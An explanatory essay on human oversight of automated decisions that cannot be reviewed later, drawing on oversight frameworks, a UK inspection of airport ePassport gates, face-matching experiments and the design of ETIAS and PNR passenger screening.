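# Human oversight of AI when decisions are urgent and cannot be reviewed later

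## What changes when a decision cannot be reviewed later

Human oversight of AI means that a person deliberately monitors an AI system and can intervene to reduce its risks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the law classes as high-risk. How much oversight can achieve depends heavily on whether people can still correct a mistake after it happens. Suppose a company's screening software rejects a good job applicant. She complains, a recruiter rereads her file, and the company invites her to an interview two weeks late. Now suppose software in an air defence unit wrongly marks an airliner as hostile and the crew launches a missile. An inquiry can later establish what went wrong, but it cannot help the people on board. The company could correct its error before or after the rejection, but the crew could correct theirs only before the launch and may have had only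 seconds to do so.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign an overseer, train them and give them a place in its structure. The framework separates the overseer's work from the mission task, which is the task the AI system performs or assists, such as sorting applications or classifying radar tracks. The follow-up action is what people or machines then do because of the result, such as sending a rejection letter or firing a weapon. In some systems, software triggers the follow-up action directly. In others, called decision-support systems, the software only recommends or ranks options and a person formally decides. The difference can be small. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025)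 that a decision becomes automated in effect if the person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

The point of no return is the moment after which an intervention can no longer prevent the harm. The decision window runs from when the overseer can first see a result until that moment. Later review means checking a decision after it has taken effect, whether to reverse it or to learn from it. The rejection letter itself does the job applicant fairly little damage, and most of the loss becomes permanent only when the company hires somebody else. A reviewer who opens the file before then can repair nearly everything. So even a reversible decision may be reversible only for a limited time, and its difference from the missile is one of degree, though a very large one.

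### Little time, irreversibility and tight coupling

The missile case combines three separate difficulties: someone must decide soon, nobody can take the action back, and the action follows closely on the system's result. The third is tight coupling, a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that major accidents become almost inevitable in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, summarises tight coupling as dependence on time, meaning that a process must finish within a certain period once someone has started it. Perrow's other signs of tight coupling include a fixed order of steps, a single way of reaching the goal and little slack in supplies or staff.

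A university *Book Review* of Perrow adds that a process is not tightly coupled if it unfolds slowly relative to human thinking. It also notes that tight coupling makes an operator more likely to make things worse by intervening, since the operator may have misread the problem. In an AI system, the coupling that matters most to an overseer is between the mission task's result and the follow-up action. This coupling is tight when it leaves little time or slack to intervene.

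Each of the three can occur without the others:

- A content moderator has ten seconds per flagged post to meet a quota, but nothing happens until she clicks and a colleague can restore the post tomorrow.
- A surgical team takes a month to decide whether to follow an AI system's advice and remove a kidney.
- A mail filter moves a message to the junk folder the instant it scores it, though nobody is in a hurry for the message and one click brings it back.

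The moderator has little time, the surgeons face an irreversible decision, and the mail filter is tightly coupled to its folder. Distinguishing these problems is useful because their remedies differ. An engineer can loosen the coupling by inserting a pause between result and action, and a manager can ease time pressure by relaxing a quota. But the engineer cannot slow an incoming missile, and neither of them can undo the removal of a kidney.

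### Gates, vetoes and limits

Human oversight is often described as putting a person "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) instead distinguish roles causally, by whether the process would produce an effective decision if the person contributed nothing. If it would not, the person holds an approval gate. If it would, but the person can stop or change the output in time, the person has a veto window. The two are adjacent levels on a widely used scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to object before it acts. On the scale, this step is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux treat it as a change in kind. Their reading seems better for urgent decisions, because an overseer who looks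 away or runs out of time blocks the action under an approval gate but permits it under a veto window.

Requiring a person to approve each output does not ensure that they exercise judgement. Baum and Laux hold that somebody who approves everything by routine provides no oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people overseeing AI agents in less critical tasks, takes the same view. Baum and Laux go further, arguing that a true overseer stands outside the default chain of decision, so a person who must approve each output is part of the process that needs overseeing. They allow one person to fill both roles, but warn of conflicts of interest and lost distance, and suggest that an independent overseer at a higher level can partly compensate. A small crew under time pressure may have no alternative to combining the roles.

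Their taxonomy also sorts oversight by when it happens. In real-time oversight, which they call synchronous, a person watches operations and can intervene at once. In later, or asynchronous, oversight, a person reads logs or audits from time to time. In anticipatory oversight, a person sets constraints before the system runs and revises them between runs. Oversight counts as real-time if the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. If a university lets software mark exams but holds the marks for a week while staff check them, that is real-time oversight with a delay. A dashboard that shows each payment one second after it becomes final offers only later oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) applies the same test to software agents. If an agent asks its user only after taking an irreversible action, the user has been notified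 but has no control over the action.

Baum and Laux illustrate anticipatory oversight with automatic emergency braking. The car brakes too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, but a person may be able to adjust the sensitivity threshold or the trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law. Their definition requires that such choices can be revised during the system's life; otherwise, they are ordinary design. Setting limits in advance is appealing when there is very little time to decide, but the person judges a class of situations and never sees the one at hand.

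Their description of later oversight is too narrow for the job applicant's case, because it covers only changes to the system's future behaviour, such as new parameters or retraining. It leaves out the recruiter who rereads a file and corrects the old decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) includes reversing faulty decisions, and the table below follows that paper.

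| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Can the person still prevent harm from this decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | No follow-up action | Yes, until they approve |
| Veto window | The system acts | Yes, until the window closes |
| Limits set in advance | The system acts within the limits | Only if the limits fit the case |
| Later review | The decision stands | No, but they may be able to repair it |

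In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for measures that people take before or during operation to prevent failures. "Oversight" mostly happens afterwards or at the level of policy, where it detects failures, remedies them or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. Live monitoring, which they call active oversight, is a mixed case because it prevents harm only by triggering a control. Other writers, including Gaube and colleagues, use "human oversight" for the whole range, which is the more common usage. The narrower definition is still useful as a warning that an organisation can have plenty of oversight and no means of preventing failures. Manheim and Homewood also point out that live monitoring fails for more than one reason. A car's fuel injection runs too quickly for a person to supervise. Code that a language model writes for a large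 software system may arrive slowly enough, but often even the developers do not understand its effects, so watching it achieves little.

Organisations can divide oversight among several people. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers, using a hospital as their example. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report. In the systemic layer, a designer looks for drift in performance over many scans and may retrain the model. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties and can order the retraining. All three repeatedly monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. But unless the treatment that follows can still be reversed, only the radiologist can help the patient whose scan is on the screen. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes a similar division and concludes that agents that perform irreversible actions need real-time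 intervention, such as a confirmation prompt before any high-impact step.

### What a short window takes from the overseer

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk effectively. Causal power means that the overseer can change the system or its effects, which an overseer with a broken stop button may be unable to do. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies. Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the other interests involved. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

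A short window threatens epistemic access first, because someone with a few seconds to react to a warning may not find out what it is about. In extreme cases it also removes causal power, because someone with a split second to override the system may not manage to press the button. Sterz and colleagues do not list time pressure as a threat to self-control or intentions, which seems right for a single urgent moment. The hours before that moment are different, since they observe that overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

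Oversight can be effective even when a decision must be made very quickly. Sterz and colleagues imagine a worker who sees a factory robot about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex, with milliseconds to spare. They count this as a real decision and as effective oversight, though they admit in a footnote that it could be called a mere jolt. Oversight works here because the danger is obvious at a glance and there is only one sensible response. The EDPS similarly notes that checking whether a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence.

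One can write the requirement as a time condition. Real-time intervention can prevent the harm only if

noticing + judging + acting + system response < decision window

where each term is a length of time. Take an invented packing machine with a window of ten seconds. The overseer needs three seconds to notice a fault, four to judge it and one to reach the switch, and the machine needs one more to halt. That makes nine, and the intervention succeeds. Give the same person three machines to watch, so that noticing takes five seconds, and the total rises to eleven. The switch still works and the overseer is as competent as before, but the harm happens anyway. Delays in the display count too. Gaube and colleagues note that the lag between the first sign of trouble and the possible failure limits what timely intervention can do, and a sign that reaches the screen late has already used up part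 of that lag.

Under a veto window, the action goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. Under an approval gate, the system can in principle wait indefinitely, but outside pressure from a queue, a commander or an approaching aircraft can tempt the person to cut their judgement short and approve early. Because they responded in time, they appear to have had long enough to decide, even though they never finished forming a view.

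Automation bias makes this worse. It is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against one's own better evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Sterz and colleagues expect it especially with systems that usually perform well. Aviation research cited by the EDPS suggests that time-critical settings can aggravate it, and experimenters have also tested whether this happens with AI advice.

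### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that all errors are equally harmful. An AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A real-time overseer catches 60% of the errors, or 12, so 8 pass. If the decisions are reversible, later review finds 80% of those 8, or 6.4 on average, and undoes 90% of the harm they cause. That removes 5.76 errors' worth of harm and leaves about 2.2.

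If nobody can undo anything, all 8 errors the overseer missed remain. To bring the harm back down to 2.2 through real-time oversight alone, the overseer would have to catch nearly 18 of the 20 errors, or about 89%. An overseer who used to miss two errors in five could miss only one in nine to meet that target, and would very likely have less time to catch them.

The general form is short. Let *c* be the share of errors caught in real time, *f* the share of the remaining errors that later review finds, and *r* the share of harm that it reverses in those. The fraction of the original harm that survives is (1 − *c*)(1 − *fr*). Without reversal, the catch rate needed to do equally well is

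1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *fr*)

which gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.888 for the figures above.

The result depends on how good the later review is. If it finds only 40% of the remaining errors and undoes half the harm in each, harm equivalent to 6.4 errors remains, the same as if overseers had caught 68% of errors in real time with no later review. Being able to reverse a decision in principle gives little protection if the person it affects never learns of the mistake. Manheim and Homewood give bank fraud as an example of reversal working, since the bank sometimes discovers the fraud soon enough to cancel the transaction. They also stress that errors must be detected before they can be reversed, and that detection can be slow or fail altogether, as when a predictive policing system generates data that hide its own errors. The 80% in the example may also be too high because the errors that got past the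 first overseer are probably harder to spot than the average one.

The example so far leaves out false alarms. An overseer who tries to raise the catch rate from 60% to 89% will probably intervene on weaker evidence and stop some correct decisions. Mistakenly stopping 2% of the 980 correct decisions would block about 20 of them, slightly more than the number of errors caught. Whether the higher catch rate is worthwhile depends on how much harm it does to block a correct action.

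### After an irreversible mistake

Later review is still useful when the harm is permanent. Manheim and Homewood say it can give management a reason to reduce risks beforehand, help an organisation avoid repeating a failure, and warn other firms. They therefore argue against letting companies settle accidents in secret, because others cannot learn from an accident that is hidden. But firms have reasons to hide failures, or at least not to look very hard for them. Reviewers can also learn plenty from a system that makes thousands of similar decisions a day, but very little from a weapon that fires twice in ten years, and each lesson comes after the damage.

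Review can also assign responsibility, and it should take into account how long the overseer had to act. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. They caution against applying this directly to law. If they are right, an overseer who had three seconds to interpret an ambiguous warning was not morally responsible for failing to prevent the outcome, and an inquiry should examine the people who set the three-second limit. Inquiries do not always do this. Gaube and colleagues cite work on how organisations shift blame for failures from designers to individual overseers, who become scapegoats.

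Making a system wait for a person's approval before every irreversible action works where there is a safe default, meaning a state the system can fall back to, with tolerable consequences, if no one responds. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a seminar where the working group on hiring found it unclear what a "safe state" means for a process that does not run in real time. The group on automated driving asked whether a safe state always exists for a vehicle, and whether anyone can enforce it unconditionally.

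Where no safe default exists, waiting can do permanent harm, just as acting can. An insulin pump that pauses until somebody answers may withhold insulin that the patient needs. An air defence crew that holds fire to confirm its target may fail to stop a real attack. Designers can sometimes reduce the harm from waiting. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that when an agent needs approval for one action, the software should suspend only the steps that depend on it and continue with the rest. A default can also stop being safe without any change to the software. In an example from Manheim and Homewood, a self-driving car responds to trouble by pulling over and awaiting instructions, on the assumption that somebody is there to notice if this goes wrong. That assumption may no longer hold if the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside.

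## Automated passport gates at airports

At an automated passport gate, keeping the door shut is a safe default. If the software does not recognise a traveller, an officer checks the passport by hand and the traveller loses a few minutes in a queue. Opening the door to the wrong person is much harder to correct. Someone who has entered on another person's passport can leave the airport within minutes, and usually nobody there knows to look for them.

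British ports of entry had 293 ePassport gates in 2023, fifteen years after the first ones opened, according to *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024). David Neal was then the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, and his inspectors spent three days watching officers supervise the gates.

### From passport chip to open door

Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) set out what a gate has to do. Frontex is the EU's border agency. A typical crossing goes like this:

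1. The traveller places the passport on a reader, which copies the photograph and personal details from the chip. Software checks that the issuing country signed the data and that nobody has altered them.
2. The system looks the traveller up in border records and checks whether he or she may use the gate at all.
3. A camera photographs the traveller's face.
4. Software converts the chip photograph and the live photograph into templates, which are lists of numbers, and calculates how similar they are.
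5. If the similarity reaches a set threshold and the other checks raise no problem, the exit door opens. Otherwise the gate refers the traveller to an officer.

In some gates, a valid passport opens an entry door, and the face check happens between that door and the exit.

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, give the usual length of a template as 128 to 512 numbers. For two templates *a* and *b*, a common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

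*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The software declares a match if *s* is at least as high as the threshold. A false acceptance happens when an impostor's score reaches the threshold, and a false rejection when the score of the passport's rightful holder falls below it. Raising the threshold makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common. The same score can mean different things in different systems. The research system that Carragher and Hancock used counted 0.40 and above as a match, and other systems use different thresholds.

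Travellers referred to an officer cannot enter until that officer approves them (an approval gate), and the officer can take several minutes to ask questions and examine the passport. The officer who monitors the gates on a screen can only intervene to stop a traveller (a veto window), and has little time to do so because the software compares the faces in seconds. The decision becomes irreversible when the traveller leaves the control area, a little after the door opens, because until then colleagues may still catch the traveller in the arrivals hall.

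Frontex rules out unsupervised gates and says that one border guard can typically supervise three to ten of them, with an average of five in the countries that had gates in 2015. If each gate admitted one traveller every 20 seconds (an invented figure), a guard would have four seconds per traveller with five gates and two seconds with ten. Nobody can compare every face carefully at that rate, so the guard has to look for signs of trouble and rely on the software for the rest.

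### How rarely an officer meets an impostor

*Human-computer interaction in face matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites Frontex for an expected false acceptance rate of 0.1% and a false rejection rate of 5–10%. Carragher and Hancock also cite Frontex but put the limit on false rejections at 5%. The table applies the wider range to 10,000 travellers and assumes that ten of them are impostors. The figure of ten is only illustrative, because successful impostors go uncounted.

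| | Referred to an officer | Admitted by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 9,990 genuine travellers | about 500–1,000 | about 8,990–9,490 |
| 10 impostors (assumed) | 9.99 | 0.01 |

The referrals officer therefore sees 500 to 1,000 genuine travellers and ten impostors, so only 1–2% of referrals are impostors. With one impostor per 10,000 travellers instead of ten, the share drops to 0.1–0.2%.

The monitoring officer has a far harder search. If the gate wrongly accepts an average of 0.01 impostors among some 9,000 admitted travellers, that is one in roughly 900,000, and an officer could work for years without seeing one.

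On these figures, most of the risk of admitting an impostor is at the referrals desk. If the officer there misses one impostor in ten, one impostor gets in, which is a hundred times as many as the gate let through. Referring a traveller to an officer is therefore safe only if the officer judges correctly. The officer's approval is as hard to reverse as the gate's, but the officer has much more time to decide.

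The false acceptance rate may understate how often the gates would accept a real impostor. Frontex notes that the rate is normally based on passive impostors, who present someone else's passport without trying to look like its owner. A real impostor would probably choose the passport of someone who looks similar. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) mentions Shamima Begum, who left the UK in 2015 on her older sister's passport. If the gates accepted one such lookalike in ten, one of the ten assumed impostors would get through, and the monitoring officer would still have to find that person among about 9,000 others.

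The newest software probably has a lower false rejection rate. According to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), modern systems can keep false rejections below 1% on the kind of images that governments use, although poor image quality raises the rate. At 1%, the officer would see about 100 genuine travellers and ten impostors, so one in eleven of the people referred would be an impostor. This would make the officer's work much easier if the gates referred people only when the face match failed, but in 2023 the gates at British airports also referred people for other reasons.

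### Three airports in May 2023

Neal's inspectors visited Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted. They watched officers at work, talked to staff, managers and the airport operators, and read twelve pieces of evidence from the Home Office, the ministry in charge. They looked at the people around the gates and did not test how well the software matched faces, so their findings cover the conditions for oversight but not how many impostors got in.

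Officers from Border Force, which runs British passport control, do three jobs at the gates. The roving officer watches the queue for children at risk and anyone else who should be checked more closely. The monitoring officer supervises the gates on screens and can intervene to some extent. The referrals officer deals face to face with travellers the gates reject.

Border Force's procedures recommend no more than 30 minutes of continuous monitoring and set a maximum of one hour. Neal found in 2021 that officers were exceeding this. The Home Office accepted his recommendation to enforce the one-hour limit, and by May 2023 it regarded the matter as closed because it had reissued the instructions. Yet officers at all three airports said they regularly went over the hour. Inspectors at Stansted saw officers monitor for an hour and three quarters, and an officer at Luton reported almost two hours.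 The limit has some basis in research, as Fysh and Bindemann cite experiments in which people got considerably worse at noticing mismatched faces during one long session.

Many officers also lacked radios. At Heathrow, officers shouted or waved to each other across the hall. Three monitoring officers at Stansted shared one radio, and the referrals officers there had neither a radio nor a desk telephone. Luton was better equipped, though the inspection report is inconsistent on whether its referrals officers had radios. A radio gives officers more time to stop a traveller. Once the door has opened, the monitoring officer can no longer use the gate to stop anyone, but a colleague in the hall can still stop the traveller if the message arrives before they leave.

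At Heathrow, inspectors saw a referrals officer encounter a passenger who was the subject of an alert. The officer had no radio or telephone and left the desk to process the alert without telling the duty manager. The monitoring officer, who was supposed to be watching the gates, rang the managers on his mobile phone. Eight minutes passed before a manager came to the desk and asked whether somebody had called. At Stansted, referrals officers left their desks to knock on the managers' window, and some failed to secure the barrier behind them, so a traveller whom the gate had correctly refused could have walked past the empty desk.

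Other duties also took up the officers' attention. Border Force recommends at least two roving officers when ten or more gates are open, but inspectors saw only one at each airport, even with 30 gates open at Stansted. Roving officers spent time managing queues and explaining the gates to passengers. The gates at Stansted failed four times in two hours, so monitoring officers had to log faults and restart equipment.

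The inspectors credited one monitoring officer's quick response with preventing a breach. The exit doors of a gate had stuck open, which would have let the next traveller walk out unchecked. The officer noticed at once, left the station despite Border Force guidance advising against it, intercepted the passenger and asked a colleague to confirm that the system had properly cleared the last person to use the gate. The officer could succeed because a stuck door is visible at a glance. When the system wrongly accepts a face, there is no such sign, because the door opens normally and the screen shows a match.

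Much of the work at the referrals desks was unrelated to face matching. Luton and Stansted receive many EU nationals who have applied for settled status, the right of residence that the UK created for them after leaving the EU. The gates often rejected these travellers because an old, unsuccessful application remained on Home Office systems, even if a later one had succeeded. Stansted had six referrals officers on duty to handle the workload. These referrals are in addition to the false rejections in the table, so for any given number of impostors, their share of the travellers at the desks was probably even lower than the table shows.

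Referrals officers also had a facial recognition camera at the desk to help them catch impostors, and procedures told them to actively consider using it. Inspectors did not see anyone use it at any of the three airports. Neal suggests that the many referrals caused by old records may explain this. If so, the old records weakened the check on impostors as well as lengthening the queue, because officers had learned to expect an administrative problem.

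Neal concluded that border protection was "neither effective nor efficient". He had good evidence for his criticism of staffing and equipment, particularly since he had raised the one-hour limit before and the Home Office had agreed to it. But three days of observation could not establish how many people entered wrongly. His evidence also describes conditions in May 2023, and Border Force may have changed its rosters and equipment since.

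### What a displayed verdict does to human judgement

Better rosters and more radios would not help officers who cannot tell when the software has made a mistake. Psychologists have tested whether people can spot such mistakes by showing them pairs of photographs together with a machine's verdict. Matching strangers' faces is hard even without the verdict. Carragher and Hancock report error rates of 10–20% with good photographs, and above 30% with more realistic variation. In a study they cite, passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, with individual scores from 57% to 95%.

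Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments with 30 students each. Every student judged 210 pairs of photographs: 195 showed the same person and 15 showed two different people. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved", to imitate a gate operator's screen. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest. The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels, and the second to check each pair carefully because some labels would be wrong.

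| Instruction and type of pair | Correct label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore labels, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore labels, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check labels, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check labels, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

A gate's false acceptance corresponds to a pair of different people labelled "same". Students who were asked to check the labels judged 48% of these pairs correctly, compared with 69% when the label gave no verdict. Asking them to check therefore did not stop the wrong label from making their judgments worse.

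In the third experiment the labels contained no errors for the first two thirds of the task, which encouraged students to trust them. In the last third, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points for pairs showing the same person and 39 points for pairs showing different people. This design is closer to the situation of an officer whose software is nearly always right. But each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people, so the 39-point figure is based on thirty judgements.

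The labels in these experiments were wrong far more often than a real gate would be. Carragher and Hancock based their labels on a real algorithm and told participants how accurate it would be. In their first experiment, 53 people judged half the photographs alone and half with labels that were 97.6% accurate. Their accuracy rose from 75% alone to 83% with the labels, while a comparison group of 46 people who received no help stayed at 75%. The assisted group would have scored 97.6% by copying every label, but they overruled many correct labels and accepted wrong ones.

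This is a good argument against making an officer approve every match. With software this accurate, requiring approval would slow everybody down and probably add more errors than it removed. The usual reply is that machines make some mistakes that any person would notice, and Fysh and Bindemann cite reports of gates that accepted men using women's passports. In a later experiment by Carragher and Hancock, however, participants often failed to correct the algorithm's errors even though these were placed on face pairs that people normally judged correctly more than 89% of the time.

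### Rare impostors and convincing ones

People are also more likely to miss things they seldom see. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only 10% were. Later work found the same effect among professionals. Even 10% is several times the share of impostors calculated above for the referrals desk, and vastly more than a monitoring officer would see. These results can't safely be used to estimate an exact miss rate at the gates, but they suggest that officers would miss a larger share of impostors there than if impostors were common.

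In their own experiments, Mueller and colleagues used 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatched, and an algorithm that got every pair right. One group of 54 people saw the algorithm's similarity score, and another group of 56 saw only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by a similar amount, though nobody reached the algorithm's perfect accuracy. But the group that saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match", which made them more likely to miss an impostor. People who saw the score changed their minds less when it was close to the threshold between "match" and "mismatch", where an algorithm's verdict is least certain.

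Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing the score. That seems sensible, though the evidence is limited. Their algorithm made no mistakes, so the experiment could not test whether a score helps people catch mistakes. They also note that Carragher and Hancock found no extra benefit from adding a score to the verdict. An officer monitoring ten gates might at least use a score near the threshold to decide which gate to look at.

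To study false acceptances, Edakoth and colleagues collected pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. They showed 801 untrained volunteers twelve pairs each, nine of which were false matches. At the lowest security setting tested, where the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest setting, where the software wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. Stricter settings remove the easy mistakes and leave pairs of people who look very much alike.

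Strict settings admit far fewer impostors overall, although according to the study they can increase risk where an organisation relies on human review. In 100,000 attempts by impostors, a setting that lets through one in 1,000 produces 100 false acceptances, of which reviewers would miss roughly eight or nine. A setting that lets through one in 100,000 produces a single false acceptance, which they would miss about a fifth of the time. Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of errors at the strict setting, and a manager who counts on them to catch four in five should know that the share depends on the software's settings. It also depends on the algorithm. At the strictest setting, reviewers missed nearly twice as many errors from some products as from others, although the products were about equally accurate.

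These volunteers had advantages that no monitoring officer has: they had no time limit, saw no verdict from the software, and were shown mostly impostor pairs. They were also quick to suspect people, recognising only 67% of the genuine pairs. An officer who stopped a third of genuine travellers would bring the gates to a halt, so a real officer has to be much less suspicious and will probably miss more impostors.

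Passport photographs can also deceive both the software and the officer. A morph blends two people's faces into an image that resembles both. If a passport office accepts one, the chip is authentic and its signature valid, but either person may be able to pass the face check. *Man vs Machine* (2026), from the EU-funded EINSTEIN Consortium, reports on a study of 572 people, including border guards, document examiners and students. They compared a document photograph with a trusted live one and judged whether the document photograph was a morph. Border guards were right 64.7% of the time and specialists in face comparison 72.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

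*Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022) found border guards much less accurate without the live photograph. Officers at a gate do have a live image, so the 64.7% figure is more relevant to them. But the guards in the study knew they were looking for morphs and could concentrate on one pair at a time. The consortium suggests using software to detect morphs and sending officers the cases where it is uncertain. This would use officers' time better than asking them to watch everyone, but it would not catch a morph that the software confidently passes as genuine.

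### From the laboratory to a live gate

None of these experiments measured how often officers at a working gate miss impostors. Most used still photographs and participants without professional training. A real officer sees a moving person who may be nervous or travelling with an unlikely companion, and the referrals officer can ask where the passenger is going and why. These advantages could make officers better than the laboratory figures suggest. But monitoring officers divide their attention between several gates, get tired, and almost never meet an impostor. They also have duties towards children and other vulnerable travellers, which the experiments leave out. Face-matching scores cannot establish whether the advantages outweigh these difficulties. Experiments show that a displayed verdict sways people, so it is doubtful that an officer's glance at the screen is an independent check.

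Later review is a poor substitute for oversight at the gate because wrongful admissions are harder to discover than wrongful referrals. Genuine travellers sent to the referrals queue complain, and officers at Luton described that queue as full of unhappy people. An impostor whom the gate admits has good reason to keep quiet. Rechecking the photographs would require storing them, and Frontex advises against storing data that identify travellers without proper justification. Even a successful recheck would show only that an unidentified person had entered some time ago.

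Review could still improve the gates for future travellers, but British managers had lost much of the information needed for it. Before a change of computer system in 2021, they could see how many travellers each gate had handled and how many it had referred because of a failed face check, an unreadable passport or some other cause. By 2023, they received weekly totals, from which they could not tell whether a longer queue came from bad cameras or old immigration records. The new system still showed the referrals officer a reason code for each traveller, but not in a form that managers could analyse.

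The EU planned closer measurement for its Entry/Exit System, a database of travellers from outside the EU that holds four fingerprints and a facial image per person. Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for entry exit system* reported in 2019 that an EU agency would measure the system's accuracy at least once a month. The standards allow a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, or about ten wrong matches to somebody else's record in 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database. Such measurements can reveal software faults, but they do not assess the officer who sees the results.

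Testing the officers directly would require impostors whose identity the testers already know. Frontex's guidelines recommend penetration testing, in which authorised people try to get past a system's defences. Border staff could extend this to the whole checkpoint by sending colleagues through with borrowed passports and recording who stops them, at the gate or at the desk. Managers would get a miss rate measured under real conditions, and officers would get some practice at a task they almost never face on ordinary shifts.

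## Advance passenger screening, where later review is possible

Border authorities can do some checks before a traveller arrives. The EU plans to make visitors who need no visa apply for permission online before they travel. At present, according to the Slovenian Police, border authorities assess the risk such travellers pose only when they arrive. If software wrongly flags someone who is still at home, an official has hours or days to read the file, and a refused traveller can appeal.

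The EU adopted the law for the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) in 2018, but the system has never been in operation, so for now one can judge only its design. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* reported in November 2026 that the EU was still not accepting applications, after planned launches in 2023, 2024, 2025 and late 2026 had all slipped. When the EU postponed the launch again in August, *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain* (Donmez, 2026) linked the uncertainty about the date to technical faults and long queues at the Entry/Exit System. Poland reportedly expects a start between April and June 2027, but the EU has set no date.

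### How ETIAS should work

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), an application goes through these steps:

1. The traveller fills in an online form with personal and passport details, education, occupation, criminal convictions and recent stays in conflict zones, and pays €20.
2. Software compares the answers with EU and international police and border databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules.
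3. If nothing matches, the software issues the authorisation without any human involvement.
4. If something matches (a "hit"), staff of a central unit at Frontex have up to 12 hours to check whether the record really concerns the applicant. If it does not, the software issues the authorisation.
5. If the hit stands, a national unit in one of the participating countries examines the application and decides.

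The watchlist and the screening rules can flag people who are not known offenders. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) explains that the watchlist can include people whom the authorities have reasonable grounds to believe will commit a serious crime. The screening rules are a form of profiling. They compare traits such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation with combinations that the authorities associate with a security, migration or health risk. A match with these combinations gives little information about the individual, and the Regulation forbids the national unit to refuse anyone automatically because of it.

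The official has less freedom with some other hits. If a database lists the passport as stolen, or contains an order to refuse the traveller entry, the national unit must refuse the application. An official who suspects that the database is wrong can't simply overrule it, and the traveller has to get the record corrected. The other grounds for refusal are a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk, failure to supply requested information or attend an interview, and serious doubts about the truth of the application. The national unit must tell the traveller which ground it relied on.

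Most ETIAS applicants should get an answer within minutes. *ETIAS*, a page on the Austrian tourist office's site austria.info, gives a limit of four days for the rest, plus up to 14 days if the authorities need more information and up to 30 if they invite the applicant to an interview. Even four days is thousands of times longer than a monitoring officer at a passport gate has for each traveller.

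In ETIAS, a confirmed hit means that an official must approve the application, and the traveller has no permission to travel until the official does. If the software finds no hit, it grants the authorisation without an official seeing the application. The authorities can later revoke an authorisation granted by mistake, and Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!* points out that border police will still check its holder on arrival.

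### Passenger records and human review

For years, similar screening has used the passenger name record (PNR), the file an airline creates when someone books a flight. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (Kuşkonmaz, 2023) lists seat, luggage weight, payment details and meal requests among the file's contents. The EU's PNR Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send these files to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state. Software there compares them with databases of wanted people and with criteria that officials set in advance, such as booking and travel patterns that suggest smuggling. Staff then review every hit and decide whether to pass it to the police, customs or another authority.

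Airlines send the data 24 to 48 hours before departure and again when the flight closes. The unit therefore has a day or more to screen a passenger who booked early, but only the length of the flight and the walk to passport control to screen someone who buys a ticket at the airport. If the passenger is leaving the EU, time may run out when the plane takes off.

Human review in PNR screening is also an approval gate. If the reviewer does nothing, the police receive no hit and the passenger goes through the normal border check. A delay may therefore help a criminal, whereas in ETIAS it hurts the traveller.

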